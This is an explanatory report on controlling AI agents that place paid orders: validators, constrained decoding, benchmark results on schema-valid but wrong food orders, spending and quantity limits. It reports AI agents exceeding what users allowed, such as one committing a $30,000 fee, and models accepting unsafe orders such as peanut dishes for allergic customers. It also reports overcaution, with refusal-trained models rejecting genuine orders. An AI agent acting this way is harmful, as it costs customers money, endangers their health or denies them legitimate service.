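# Human oversight of AI agents that place and pay for orders: limits, order checks and audit

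## How a conversation becomes a paid order

An ordering agent is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) with tools for turning a customer's request into an order and submitting it for payment. By late 2026 OpenAI, Meta and Amazon all ran agents that could complete a purchase. A mistake by such an agent costs somebody money, and a mistake in a food order can also make someone ill.

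Human oversight of an ordering agent is the control that people keep over what it buys. Before the order, the customer or the shop can limit what the agent may choose and spend. At the order, automatic checks and the customer's approval provide control. Afterwards, people can examine records of what happened and test how the agent behaves. The timing of these controls matters. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* describes how Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a San Francisco startup, asked an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent got him one for $30,000, which he could not afford. A price ceiling would have ruled out the deal, and a request for approval would have shown him the fee while he could still refuse, but a record could only have helped him dispute the bill.

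### The Lotus Kitchen order

This section follows a small, invented order at a fictional restaurant from start to finish. A customer writes to an ordering agent: "Dinner for two from Lotus Kitchen, under £40 in all. No peanuts for me, and only one of the two bowls with avocado."

The restaurant's backend cannot work from that sentence. The backend is the set of systems that reserve stock, charge money and start the cooking. It needs a payload, which is structured data with fixed fields for the items, quantities, options, address and total. For this dinner, the payload might look as follows.

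```json
{
  "shop": "Lotus Kitchen",
  "items": [
    {"item": "bowl", "quantity": 1,
     "options": ["avocado", "no peanuts"], "price": 14.50},
    {"item": "bowl", "quantity": 1,
     "options": ["no peanuts"], "price": 13.00}
  ],
  "delivery": 3.50,
  "service": 1.50,
  "total": 32.50,
  "currency": "GBP",
  "address": "customer's home address"
}
```

The bowls come to £27.50 and the two fees add £5.00, so the total of £32.50 is £7.50 under the customer's ceiling. The customer did not specify who will eat which bowl, so this payload leaves peanuts out of both, which is a decision the customer never made. A well-formed payload can still be wrong, because a version with peanuts in one bowl could have the same fields and total but put the customer in hospital.

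### From the sentence to the kitchen

The model has no built-in record of tonight's menu, so before it answers, the software around it searches the catalogue (the shop's authoritative list of items, options, prices and availability) and adds the matching entries to the model's input. These entries, along with any shop policies or web pages added with them, are the retrieved content. If the entries are out of date or incomplete, so is the model's information about the shop. This happened with ChatGPT's first checkout feature. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* reports that chatbots mostly got their product data by scraping shops' websites or from bulk feeds, had little information about stock, and sometimes showed people items that had sold out.

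Once the model has the menu, it writes a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a function, such as `place_order`, and supplies the values the function needs. Ordinary software, not the model, then reads the call, assembles the payload and determines whether to send it on. Most of the control people have at the moment of ordering depends on this separation between writing a call and executing it. The shop also influences which calls are available. Walmart's Agent Gateway, for instance, is a server that approved agents connect to through the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic developed for giving agents access to outside tools. UA.News' *Walmart launches Agent Gateway for shopping via AI agents* describes the gateway as a way to search the catalogue and buy from it.

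The payload next goes to a validator, which is deterministic code outside the model that checks the payload before it reaches the backend. For the dinner, it would check whether Lotus Kitchen sells this bowl, whether £14.50 is the current price with avocado, whether the sum is right and whether it stays under £40. A well-built validator fails closed, meaning that it stops the order or asks the customer when a check fails or cannot finish.

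The customer then approves this one order, a step known as confirmation, and the payment goes ahead. In ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026, the agent presents the merchant, the items, the total and the card, and the customer approves with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check. The payment network issues a token only after this approval, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026). The token is a substitute card number with its own expiry date and security code, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one.

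After the customer approves a purchase, they must still wait for the merchant to confirm it, and the merchant's fraud system may decline it because an agent made it, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Lets AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026). A receipt is a signed message from the shop or the payment processor that accepts or refuses the purchase. If the purchase is accepted, fulfilment begins, and the kitchen cooks the food and a courier sets off.

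The table shows who can stop the Lotus Kitchen order at each point. Its last column is inferred for this invented example, because cancellation charges vary between shops.

| Step | Who can stop the order | What undoing it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The customer | Another message |
| Retrieval | The restaurant, by refusing access to its menu; the agent's operator | A wasted search |
| Tool call and payload | The agent's operator, whose software decides whether to execute the call | A fresh attempt by the model |
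| Checks | Whoever runs the validator, either the operator or the restaurant | A delay, or a question to the customer |
| Approval | The customer | Nothing, unless the restaurant has already set stock aside |
| Payment | The card's issuer, the payment network, the restaurant | A refund of £32.50, perhaps a dispute |
| Fulfilment | The restaurant, until cooking starts | Food worth £27.50 on the menu, and the courier's trip |

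An order is easy to undo before the card is charged, but quickly gets harder to undo afterwards. Even an order that nobody completes can hurt a shop. The Paypers' *eBay limits third-party AI agent access* (2026) reports that in October 2026 The Verge found people could use Muse, Meta's personal agent, to hold items on the consignment site The RealReal by repeatedly adding them to a basket. The site then changed its defences against bots. After a purchase, Walmart applies its standard returns procedure when an agent does something the customer did not expect. Returns work reasonably well for goods such as toasters, but a customer cannot return a dinner, and a refund does nothing for an allergic reaction. The controls that matter for Lotus Kitchen are therefore those that act before the cooking starts.

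### Whose agent it is

Either the shop or an outside company may run the agent, which affects what the agent can see and whose interests it serves. Amazon and Walmart run their own agents, Rufus and Sparky. Rufus can track a price on Amazon and complete the purchase when the price falls to a level the customer has set. A shop's own agent can draw directly on the shop's stock and prices, and the shop wants customers to buy more. Marshal Cohen, a retail adviser at the research firm Circana, says in Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026) that a shop wants the chance to show the customer its other products, and that a shop that only fills orders from somebody else's agent becomes a commodity business.

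OpenAI's personal agents (which it calls dots), Meta's Muse and the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser come from companies other than the shop and act for the customer. They can compare shops, and they skip the shops' advertising. This is part of Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, which has replied that its agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's ads. But the companies that run outside agents also need revenue. When OpenAI first put a buy button into ChatGPT, Fortune (2025) described it as a way to make money from 700 million weekly users, many of whom paid nothing. Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents* notes that OpenAI has not ruled out paid placements in what its dots suggest.

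So an agent run by Lotus Kitchen would probably have the exact ingredients of the sauce, but the restaurant would also have good reason to make it suggest a dessert for the remaining £7.50. An outside agent could find a cheaper restaurant but would have only the retrieved menu's information about the sauce. Neither operator is a neutral judge of its own agent's order, which is a reason for someone else to hold some of the checks. A single purchase can also involve both kinds of agent. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* reports that when a shopper picks a Walmart product inside Google's Gemini, Walmart's Sparky agent takes over the basket.

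### Instant Checkout and its withdrawal

Instant Checkout, the best-documented attempt to take a customer from conversation to paid order inside a chatbot, lasted about six months. OpenAI announced it on 29 September 2025 in *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025). Users in the United States could buy from Etsy sellers without leaving the chat, and OpenAI promised to add more than a million merchants on Shopify, the e-commerce platform, soon after. The customer confirmed the order, shipping and payment details by hand, and the merchant handled payment and fulfilment in its existing systems. VentureBeat described ChatGPT as passing information between the two.

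In March 2026 OpenAI gave this up and let merchants use their own checkouts. It said the first version "did not offer the level of flexibility that we aspire to provide". Etsy told Modern Retail that it had not seen a large volume of sales through the chatbot. Daniel Danker, who runs Walmart's AI products, said that conversion rates (the share of shoppers who go on to buy) were three times lower for items sold inside the chatbot than for items that required a click through to Walmart's site. He thought customers feared getting five boxes from five separate checkouts when they wanted one box. An executive at another large retailer had said that the feature lacked live stock figures, coupons, loyalty schemes and in-store collection, among other things. Few Shopify merchants were selling through it. Forrester cites a report that only a dozen were live, while Shopify counted about 30.

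Danker's figure deserves some caution because Walmart was moving its own Sparky into ChatGPT at the time and had an interest in the comparison. The chat also offered only a selection of goods, so the two groups of purchases may have differed in more than the checkout. But his account matches Etsy's, and it fits a Forrester survey from the same month in which regular chatbot users in the United States, Britain and Canada ranked completing a purchase last among their uses of chatbots. Nobody in these accounts blames wrong orders or unauthorised charges, and Instant Checkout's commercial failure is very little evidence of how accurately an agent orders.

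With ChatGPT Wallet, the agent instead uses the shop's existing checkout and pays with a token that the shop can process like any other card. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the wallet is at first available only to Pro subscribers in the United States and requires a security check for every purchase. Perez reports in *ChatGPT’s new Wallet lets AI agents shop and check out for you* that OpenAI plans to later let customers approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, product category and time. A signed record of such limits is called a mandate.

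### Which shops let agents in

An agent can use its wallet only at shops that let it buy. Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026, and twelve days later Amazon began to block it for breaking Amazon's terms of service. On 21 October Walmart announced that it would allow outside agents, according to International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026). Each outside agent gets its own profile in the customer's Walmart account. The Indian Express' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* reports that the customer can set a spending limit or require approval for every purchase, see the agent's purchases separately and revoke its access at any time. It also reports that Walmart keeps card data from the agent. Here the shop supplies the oversight controls, in the sense used in this report.

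Most other retailers fall somewhere between the two. eBay's user agreement forbids agents that place orders without human review. In November Muse also lost the ability to browse eBay reliably, though eBay denied any blanket ban. QVC lets agents complete purchases, while United Airlines prohibits them from booking flights. Reports on Gap seem to conflict. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* reported Gap selling directly inside Gemini in March, while NDTV Profit wrote during the Black Friday season that agents could browse Gap's catalogue but not buy. Both may be right if Gap accepts orders through a channel agreed with Google but refuses agents that come to its website independently. Tapestry, which owns Coach, for example, sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents off its own checkout.

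Some blocking is accidental. Muse has run into tests at Walmart that ask visitors to prove they are human, and Walmart says it did not intend them to block the agent, according to Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*. The customer cannot easily tell an accidental block from a deliberate ban.

The law has not settled whether a store may block a customer's AI agent. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet's agent, which logs into customers' Amazon accounts and places orders for them, and a federal judge barred the agent from the site in March 2026. An appeals court lifted that ban in August. It found Amazon unlikely to succeed under a federal computer-hacking law because the agent's users, not Perplexity, were accessing Amazon, as The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reported. The court left its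 ruling in place on 10 September, but the ruling covers only that law, and the underlying case continues. The ruling did not stop Amazon from blocking Muse ten days later. Since then, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has indicated that the company could work with outside agents on suitable commercial terms, and Digiday wrote after Cyber Monday that Amazon was reportedly considering reversing the block.

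Agents account for a small share of trade so far. Salesforce, which sells software to retailers, expected AI to influence 21% of online sales in the week of Cyber Monday 2026, but that figure presumably includes people who asked a chatbot for advice and then made the purchase themselves. The consultancy Bain estimates that purchases led by agents make up 0.4% of transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value. DoorDash and Uber, whose delivery businesses are the closest to the Lotus Kitchen case, have reported few orders from agents.

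## What makes an order payload correct

A shop that accepts orders from an agent has to decide whether each payload is correct, which can mean four things. A payload is parseable if software can read it as structured data. It is schema-valid if it has the required fields, with values of the required type and range. It is consistent with the catalogue if the shop currently sells those items, with those options, at those prices. It is faithful if it matches what the customer asked for. Software can check all of these except faithfulness without the customer's message.

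The table uses small changes to the Lotus Kitchen payload to show how these levels differ. The payload in each row passes the named level and all earlier ones, but fails the next.

| Change to the payload | Highest level it passes | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The closing bracket is missing | None | Software cannot read it |
| The quantity is the word "two" | Parseable | The schema requires a whole number |
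| One bowl has the option "pineapple" | Schema-valid | Lotus Kitchen does not offer pineapple |
| Both bowls have avocado | Consistent with the catalogue | The customer wanted avocado in only one |

The payload with two avocado bowls is the hardest to catch. It replaces the two item lines with a single one:

```json
{"item": "bowl", "quantity": 2,
 "options": ["avocado", "no peanuts"], "price": 14.50}
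```

The restaurant sells this bowl at this price. Two bowls cost £29.00, and £5.00 in fees brings the total to £34.00, under the customer's £40 limit. A checker can find the mistake only by comparing the order with the customer's sentence.

Designers can partly choose which checks go in the schema and which use the catalogue. Lotus Kitchen could list tonight's options in the schema as the allowed values, and "pineapple" would then fail the schema check. But somebody would have to update the schema whenever the kitchen ran out of avocado, and the standard schema language for JSON (the text format of this payload) cannot add up prices.

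A payload can also match the customer's request but fail because the catalogue does not allow it. If a customer asks for pineapple and the shop does not offer it, a payload containing "pineapple" is faithful to the request, but the kitchen cannot make the order. The agent should instead ask the customer a question or refuse the request. Semantic success, the measure that matters for an ordering agent, therefore requires a payload that both matches the customer's request and follows the shop's rules.

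Whether an order is faithful to the request sometimes depends on interpretation, as with the decision to leave peanuts out of both bowls. That is safe whoever eats which bowl, but it deprives a companion who might want peanuts. A real agent can ask the user about such cases, whereas the designers of a benchmark with one right answer per request have to decide them in advance.

### How constrained decoding works

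Most of the engineering effort on payloads has gone into making them schema-valid, and the main technique is constrained decoding. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software running the model picks one. Constrained decoding removes any token that would break the schema before the software picks. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) compares two tools for this. Outlines turns the schema into a finite state machine, which tracks how far the text has got and which tokens may come next. XGrammar turns the schema into a grammar and marks the permitted tokens with a string of bits.

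Suppose a model has just written the field name "quantity" for the avocado bowl. Its probabilities for the next token are 60% for a quotation mark (to begin the word "two"), 25% for the digit 2 and 15% for the digit 1. The schema requires a whole number, so the software blocks the quotation mark and rescales the other probabilities to 62.5% for 2 and 37.5% for 1. Either digit makes the payload valid, because the schema contains no information about how many avocado bowls this customer wants. If the software always takes the most probable token, it writes 2, and the payload is valid but wrong.

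Chavan tried both tools on 14 tasks with five small open models, which had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). With either tool, every output was schema-valid, compared with between 78.6% and 100% of a model's outputs without constraints. The constraint also fixed some of the content. On a task about a receipt, two models had written prices as text, such as "4.98" in quotation marks, but with the constraint they wrote the correct number. Another task required a web search and an email. The smallest model produced only the search, with or without constraints, and this passed the schema because only one call was required. A slightly larger model produced both calls under XGrammar, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Likewise, an order of a single bowl for two people would pass a Lotus Kitchen schema that requires at least one item.

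*Cross-TOP* (2022) describes an earlier test on burger orders in which a model entered "large" as the number of portions of french fries. Under the constraint, the model entered "a", which is valid, but then gave the size as large twice.

Constraints may sometimes make the content worse. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 research in which simple grammar constraints pushed models towards valid but poorer answers. Chavan found no such effect, but tested only 14 hand-made tasks, too few to rule it out. Accuracy rose for four of the five models and barely changed for the fifth, which was already perfect.

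### OrderBench

Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, measured how often schema-valid restaurant orders are wrong. Li built OrderBench, a set of 300 customer messages for an invented menu of seven items, each with its own sizes, permitted options, allergens and dietary labels. The messages fall evenly into ten categories:

- simple orders
- quantities and sizes
- negated options, such as a burger without onion
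- options for only some of the items (Li calls this scope)
- options that several items share
- dishes that are safe for a customer with an allergy
- dishes that conflict with an allergy
- dishes that conflict with a diet
- unavailable items
- unavailable options

Li wrote the messages from templates and the correct answers in code, so the labelling did not involve a model. Each correct answer contains the items, the customer's constraints and a status of "accepted", "needs clarification" or "rejected for safety".

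Four open models each answered every message in two modes, for a total of 2,400 calls. The models were OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-2B (the number before each "B" is billions of parameters). In prompt-only mode, the model received the schema as text, with an instruction to return only JSON. In schema mode, it received the same prompt, and the model's host also enforced the schema.

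Li defines semantic success strictly. If the restaurant should accept the order, the model must give the right status and exactly match every item, quantity, size, addition, removal and special instruction, along with any allergy or diet the customer mentioned. If the restaurant should not accept it, the model must give the right status, list no items and record the constraints exactly. An unsafe acceptance occurs when the model marks an order as accepted although it conflicts with an allergy or diet, or contains something unavailable. The term therefore covers harmless errors, such as a burger with an unavailable pineapple topping, as well as dangerous ones, such as peanuts for someone allergic to them.

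The table gives the results in percent. Unsafe acceptances occurred in only five of the ten categories, because they aren't possible in cases such as a plain order for a burger. The last column therefore shows the rate for only the 150 cases in those five categories.

| Model | Mode | Schema-valid | Right status | Semantic success | Unsafe acceptance, all 300 | Unsafe acceptance, 150 risky cases |
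|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | Prompt-only | 100.0 | 98.0 | 83.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Schema | 100.0 | 98.7 | 81.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Prompt-only | 100.0 | 78.7 | 31.3 | 15.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Schema | 100.0 | 78.0 | 30.7 | 14.3 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompt-only | 68.7 | 74.3 | 31.7 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Schema | 100.0 | 69.7 | 36.0 | 8.3 | 16.7 |
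| Gemma-2-2B | Prompt-only | 91.7 | 60.0 | 0.0 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Schema | 100.0 | 61.0 | 2.0 | 41.7 | 83.3 |

Gemma scored 61.0% for status, only one percentage point more than a program that accepted every order would score, because 180 of the 300 orders should be accepted. Gemma seems to have accepted nearly all of them. In schema mode, it accepted 125 of the 150 risky orders while producing valid JSON.

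The individual failures are easy to recognise. One customer wanted two vegan bowls, only one with avocado, and Qwen3 wrote a quantity of 2 with avocado, the same mistake as in the Lotus Kitchen example. Qwen3 also accepted fries with cheese sauce for a customer who had ruled out dairy, and Gemma accepted satay noodles for a customer who had just mentioned a peanut allergy. All three answers came from schema mode and were schema-valid.

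Which categories were hardest depends on the measure. Averaged over the four models in schema mode, semantic success was lowest for scope, at 19.2%, followed by conflicts with a diet, at 28.3%. Li's discussion describes unavailable items and options as hard, but semantic success for these was 48.3%, close to the best of any category. They stand out for unsafe acceptance, with the models accepting 51.7% of the orders for unavailable items and 40.8% of those with unavailable options, compared with 35.8% of the orders that conflicted with an allergy. Results varied widely between models. GPT-OSS handled every unavailable item and option correctly and got 70% of the scope cases right, while Llama in schema mode got none of the scope cases right.

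Each model answered the same messages in both modes, so Li could compare the modes case by case. Enforcing the schema made no detectable difference for GPT-OSS or Qwen3. GPT-OSS's semantic success fell by 1.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 5.0 to a rise of 1.7. Enforcing the schema reduced unsafe acceptance in the two smaller models, by 5.0 points for Llama (interval 2.0 to 8.0) and 3.3 points for Gemma (1.0 to 6.0).

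Schema mode also made Llama's errors harder to detect. In prompt-only mode, 94 of its 300 answers failed the schema check, so a shop could have rejected them automatically. Schema mode removed all 94 failures, but the number of fully correct answers rose only from 95 to 108. A shop that relied on the schema check alone would have accepted 192 wrong answers from Llama in schema mode.

### How far the OrderBench results can be trusted

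A few clear examples are enough to support Li's central claim that a schema-valid order can be wrong or dangerous, and OrderBench provides many. The rates it reports are much less certain, because the preprint has a single author and uses one prompt, one hosting company and a tiny menu. Each case is a single message, so the model cannot ask a question and receive an answer. The test includes no frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), and Li excluded a fifth model that often ran out of room for its response. Li also warns against reading the rates as estimates for a real restaurant.

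The strict definition of success counts some errors that would not affect the food a customer receives. GPT-OSS in schema mode, the best model, missed 56 of the 300 cases. Li's breakdown by category puts 21 of those misses among orders that conflicted with an allergy or a diet. The model accepted none of those orders, so no unsuitable food would have been served, and the misses must come from details such as an inexactly recorded diet. The other 35 misses are among the 180 orders that the restaurant could have filled, so about one in five of these orders had something wrong with it. Negated options account for 11 of the 35 and scope for 9. Some of the 35 may be trivial, since an answer that omits a default size also counts as a miss.

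The result of zero unsafe acceptances warrants more caution. If a model makes unsafe acceptances at a true rate p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Zero in 300 cases is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. Counting only the 150 cases where an unsafe acceptance can arise raises the limit to about 2% of risky orders.

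Even 2% is probably too low an upper limit, because the cases are not independent. Li produced them by rewording templates, and a model that handles one wording of a peanut allergy will probably handle a near copy. So 150 reworded messages provide less information than messages from 150 separate customers. GPT-OSS also made one unsafe acceptance in prompt-only mode, which is another reason not to conclude from its zero count that the model never makes them.

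### Orders written by people

OrderBench uses templates for its customers, and real customers write less tidily. In *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*, Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026) used 1,357 pizza and drink orders that people had written for the public benchmark PIZZA. They trained two very small models (under a billion parameters each) to turn such orders into structured data. Each result was exactly right, unparseable, a refusal, or what they call a silent error, which is output that software can read but that does not match the order.

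When the models wrote orders in JSON, almost all of their output was parseable, but their silent error rates were 14.9% and 19.1%. Ahmed and colleagues then had them write the same orders in plain words, such as "pizza 1 extra cheese pepperoni". Silent error rates fell to 4.5% and 10.0%, while unparseable outputs rose from less than 0.5% to about 5% or 6%. This is a good tradeoff for a shop, because its software can detect unparseable outputs and ask the customer again.

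Much of the improvement came from fewer errors with negation. Over a third of the larger model's silent errors in JSON involved a missing, added or misplaced "not", compared with 5% of a much smaller number in plain words. The researchers' explanation is that customers already say "no onions", so the model can copy the phrase in plain words but must translate it into a special construction in JSON. If this holds for larger models, the field where Lotus Kitchen records "no peanuts" should probably stay close to the customer's wording.

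The team also taught the models to refuse anything that was not purely an order. Refusal protects customers from wrong orders, but this training also made the models reject between 2.1% and 10.1% of the genuine orders, depending on the model and format. Greetings, thanks and stories about a party seem to have caused these rejections, since the artificial training orders contained no such small talk.

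*Clean Tickets, Wrong Orders* (Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, reports a test of one of the plain-words models running in a web browser. The model got 1,197 of the 1,357 orders exactly right, refused 27 and wrote 84 that software could not parse. The remaining 49, or 3.6%, were silent errors, including an order that left out the customer's coke. A format check would have caught the 84 but none of the 49. These models are far smaller than those in commercial shopping agents, and the benchmark has no allergies or changing stock, so the percentages are weak evidence of how ChatGPT or Muse would perform. The results do confirm that silent errors occur with human customers as well as with templates.

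### Results for frontier models

The closest evidence on frontier models comes from general tests of tool calls. When the call is an order, its arguments are the items, quantities and options. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 309 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard benchmark. They counted a task as correct only if the model made every required call with the right arguments. With calls in JSON, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.8%, Claude Sonnet 5 84.5%, GPT-5.4 79.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 72.2%. Each score has a margin of error of four or five points.

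Scores on this test evidently depend on more than how well a model understands a request, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on more than a quarter of the tasks does not mean it would get that share of dinner orders wrong. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 81.9% on the same tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol rose to 82.8% when it wrote its calls as Python code. The test's functions are also stand-ins that only return the values they receive. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compares the verdicts of this and three other tool-calling tests with human judgement. Patel and colleagues cite that audit as finding a 20% mismatch where a language model does the grading. Their own scoring avoids this problem by using fixed rules, but they accept that the benchmark's answers may contain errors.

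*PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026) separates wrong arguments from other failures, which makes it more useful for evaluating orders. The benchmark has 3,000 requests in Chinese, of which 2,500 require a tool. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave wrong arguments on 17% to 18% of those 2,500. Dates and times caused the most trouble for all three, so an agent could realistically order dinner for the wrong evening. On the other 500 requests, the models should not have called the tool but did so in 19% to 33% of cases.

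The researchers made those 500 requests deliberately difficult by rewriting candidates that a reference model had handled too easily. When they shifted the whole benchmark towards easier requests, wrong arguments fell to between 8% and 10% and unwarranted calls to between 4% and 12%. The request for two bowls is probably closer to the easier requests, although "only one with avocado" is the sort of phrase that led models to make errors in OrderBench.

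Frontier models also produce output that fits the schema but contains wrong values. Singh and colleagues asked 21 models to extract facts from articles, scanned documents and meeting transcripts into a given schema. GPT-5.4 produced schema-valid output 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its individual values were exactly right, and only 46.9% of its records were entirely right. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the figures were 97.9%, 77.9% and 44.2%. These scores are low partly because the test gives no credit for "United States" where the reference answer is "American", and because the researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could. The researchers' company also has its own model in the comparison. An ordering agent should do better, because a dinner order is much shorter than a meeting transcript, but a single wrong value still makes the whole order wrong.

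*Just A Rather Very Intelligent Spoken Agent* (2026) describes a similar weakness in a broader set of assistant tasks, where GPT-5.5 tended to finish a plausible result before checking exact identifiers and hard constraints. In an order, "no peanuts" and "under £40" are both hard constraints. None of these tests measures how often a frontier model accepts an order that it should refuse for safety, so the nearest figure for a customer with a peanut allergy is still GPT-OSS's zero out of 150.

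## Checks between the model and the shop's systems

A validator can catch many model errors by comparing the payload with the shop's own records. It runs its steps in order because each one depends on the ones before it. For example, it has to find a dish before it can look up the price.

### The validator step by step

The pseudocode below has two parts. `check` runs before the customer sees the order, and `place` runs after the customer approves it.

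```
check(text, customer):
    order = parse(text)                                 # 1
    require order fits the schema                       # 2
    for each line in order.items:
        dish = catalogue.find(line.item_id)             # 3
        require dish exists and is available
        require dish offers every option in the line
        line.price = dish.price + option prices         # 4
    order.total = sum of (price × quantity) + current fees
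    require quantities, allergens, budget and address
            to pass the rules                           # 5
    return order

place(text, customer, approved_order, key):
    order = check(text, customer)                       # 1 to 5 again
    require order == approved_order                     # 6
    submit(order, key)     # 7: retries reuse this order and key
```

An order proceeds only if every `require` passes. The customer approves the version that `check` returns, so the prices on the approval screen come from the catalogue, not the model.

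| Step | An error it catches | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Parse | Output that breaks off halfway | A missing address |
| 2. Check the schema | A missing address | Bacon as an option on ice cream |
| 3. Look up items and options | Bacon as an option on ice cream | The identifier of a different dish that the shop also sells |
| 4. Recompute prices | A total that leaves out the service fee | A wrong price in the catalogue |
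| 5. Apply the rules | Satay noodles for a customer with a recorded peanut allergy | An allergy that the model failed to record |
| 6. Compare with the approved order | A fee that rose after the approval | A mistake that the customer approved without noticing |
| 7. Submit once | A second dinner after a lost reply | The same dinner ordered through another agent |

McDonald's withdrew an AI system from its drive-throughs in 2024 after errors that included adding bacon to a customer's ice cream, according to the BBC's *Taco Bell rethinks AI drive-through after man orders 18,000 waters*. Checking that order against the catalogue would have stopped it if the catalogue offered bacon only with other dishes.

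Step 3 uses identifiers because names are ambiguous. Both dishes in the Lotus Kitchen payload are named "bowl", and if the menu had a tofu bowl and a satay bowl, a search for that name would match both. An identifier points to exactly one dish, although the model can still choose the wrong identifier.

The shop's server can supply the prices, so the model does not need to. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is an open standard for purchases through agents. In the example requests in its *Checkout Capability*, the agent's side sends only an item's identifier and a quantity, and the shop's server returns the name, price, tax and total. The payment company Adyen likewise requires the merchant's server to supply the authoritative totals and stock status. The validator can then compare the shop's total with the customer's budget.

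A strict comparison can reject a correct total because many programming languages store decimals in a binary form that cannot represent most of them exactly. In those languages, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3. Amazon avoids this problem in its food-ordering interface for the Alexa+ assistant by sending amounts as text, such as "12.99". Lotus Kitchen could also count in whole pence, so that 1,450 + 1,300 + 350 + 150 is exactly 3,250.

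An allergy rule requires both the customer's allergies and the dish's ingredients, and either may be missing. In Amazon's interface, each dish has fields for whether it contains alcohol and whether it is popular, but none for allergens. A peanut warning would have to go in the free-text description. Unless the restaurant offers "no peanuts" as an option, the customer's request would go in the free-text instructions to the kitchen. Ordinary code cannot reliably check either text. The validator should treat missing allergen data as unknown and request it, because an empty field does not mean the dish is free of peanuts.

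UCP instead lets the shop attach an allergen warning to a dish. The agent's app must show this warning next to the dish and must not let the customer dismiss it. The warning helps a customer who reads it, but it is also free text, so the validator has little to check.

### Quantity limits and 18,000 cups of water

In August 2025, a video spread showing a customer ordering 18,000 cups of water from Taco Bell's voice AI. Entrepreneur's *Taco Bell Is Replacing Drive-Thru Workers With AI* gives the date. The BBC writes that the order "seemingly crashed the system". The customer reportedly wanted to get past the AI and speak to a person (IBTimes UK, *Taco Bell is Using AI to Take Your Order at Drive-thru's*).

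None of these reports explains what checks Taco Bell had in place, but the order shows why a validator needs a quantity limit. The quantity, 18,000, is a valid whole number, and water is presumably on the menu. If the water is free, the total is zero, which is within any budget. The order also matches what the customer said. Only a quantity limit would stop it before it reached the kitchen.

A budget catches some quantity errors. The BBC reports that McDonald's system mistakenly added hundreds of dollars' worth of chicken nuggets to one order, far more than a £40 limit would have allowed.

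Amazon's interface lets a restaurant set a maximum quantity for each dish, but the field appears only when a limit applies, so a validator needs a default limit for all other dishes. The validator should also add up each dish's quantities across the whole order. If the limit is 20 cups per line and the number of lines is unlimited, an order with 900 lines of 20 cups would pass with a total of 18,000 cups.

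The right limit depends on the shop. An office might want 60 bowls, so Lotus Kitchen could have the agent ask about any order above ten bowls and refuse only what the kitchen cannot cook. No such limit would catch a second avocado bowl that the customer did not want.

### Stopping or asking when a check fails

A validator that fails closed will sometimes hold up a good order. The argument for accepting these delays is that a validator that guesses and proceeds will sometimes send a bad order, and a wrong dinner is usually much worse than a question before payment.

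To see how large the difference can be, take an invented example in which Lotus Kitchen makes £6 on this dinner, a question drives away one customer in ten, and a wrong order costs a full refund of £32.50. A question then costs 60p on average. Asking about orders that fail a check is therefore cheaper than letting them all through if more than about 1.8% of them (0.60/32.50), or one in 54, are really wrong.

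An outright refusal loses the whole £6, which raises the break-even point to about 18%. The restaurant should therefore ask the customer whenever an answer could resolve the problem, and refuse when no answer could, for example because the kitchen has closed. An allergic reaction costs far more than £32.50, so the break-even point for allergen checks is close to zero.

Failing closed also means blocking an order when a check never finishes. Adyen gives a merchant's server five seconds to respond and treats a timeout as an error. If Lotus Kitchen's catalogue does not respond, the validator cannot use yesterday's copy of the menu to confirm that the bowl is still available.

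UCP applies the same principle to discounts. An agent may tell the shop that its customer holds a store card, and the shop may show the lower price straight away. But the shop must not complete the sale until it has verified the claim or the agent has withdrawn it.

Shops may reasonably object that all these questions and refusals lose sales. In another Taco Bell clip described by the BBC, viewed more than 21.5 million times, a man orders a large Mountain Dew and the AI keeps asking what he will drink with it. A validator that repeats the same question will lose the customer too, so after one or two attempts it should pass the order to a person or end it with a clear explanation.

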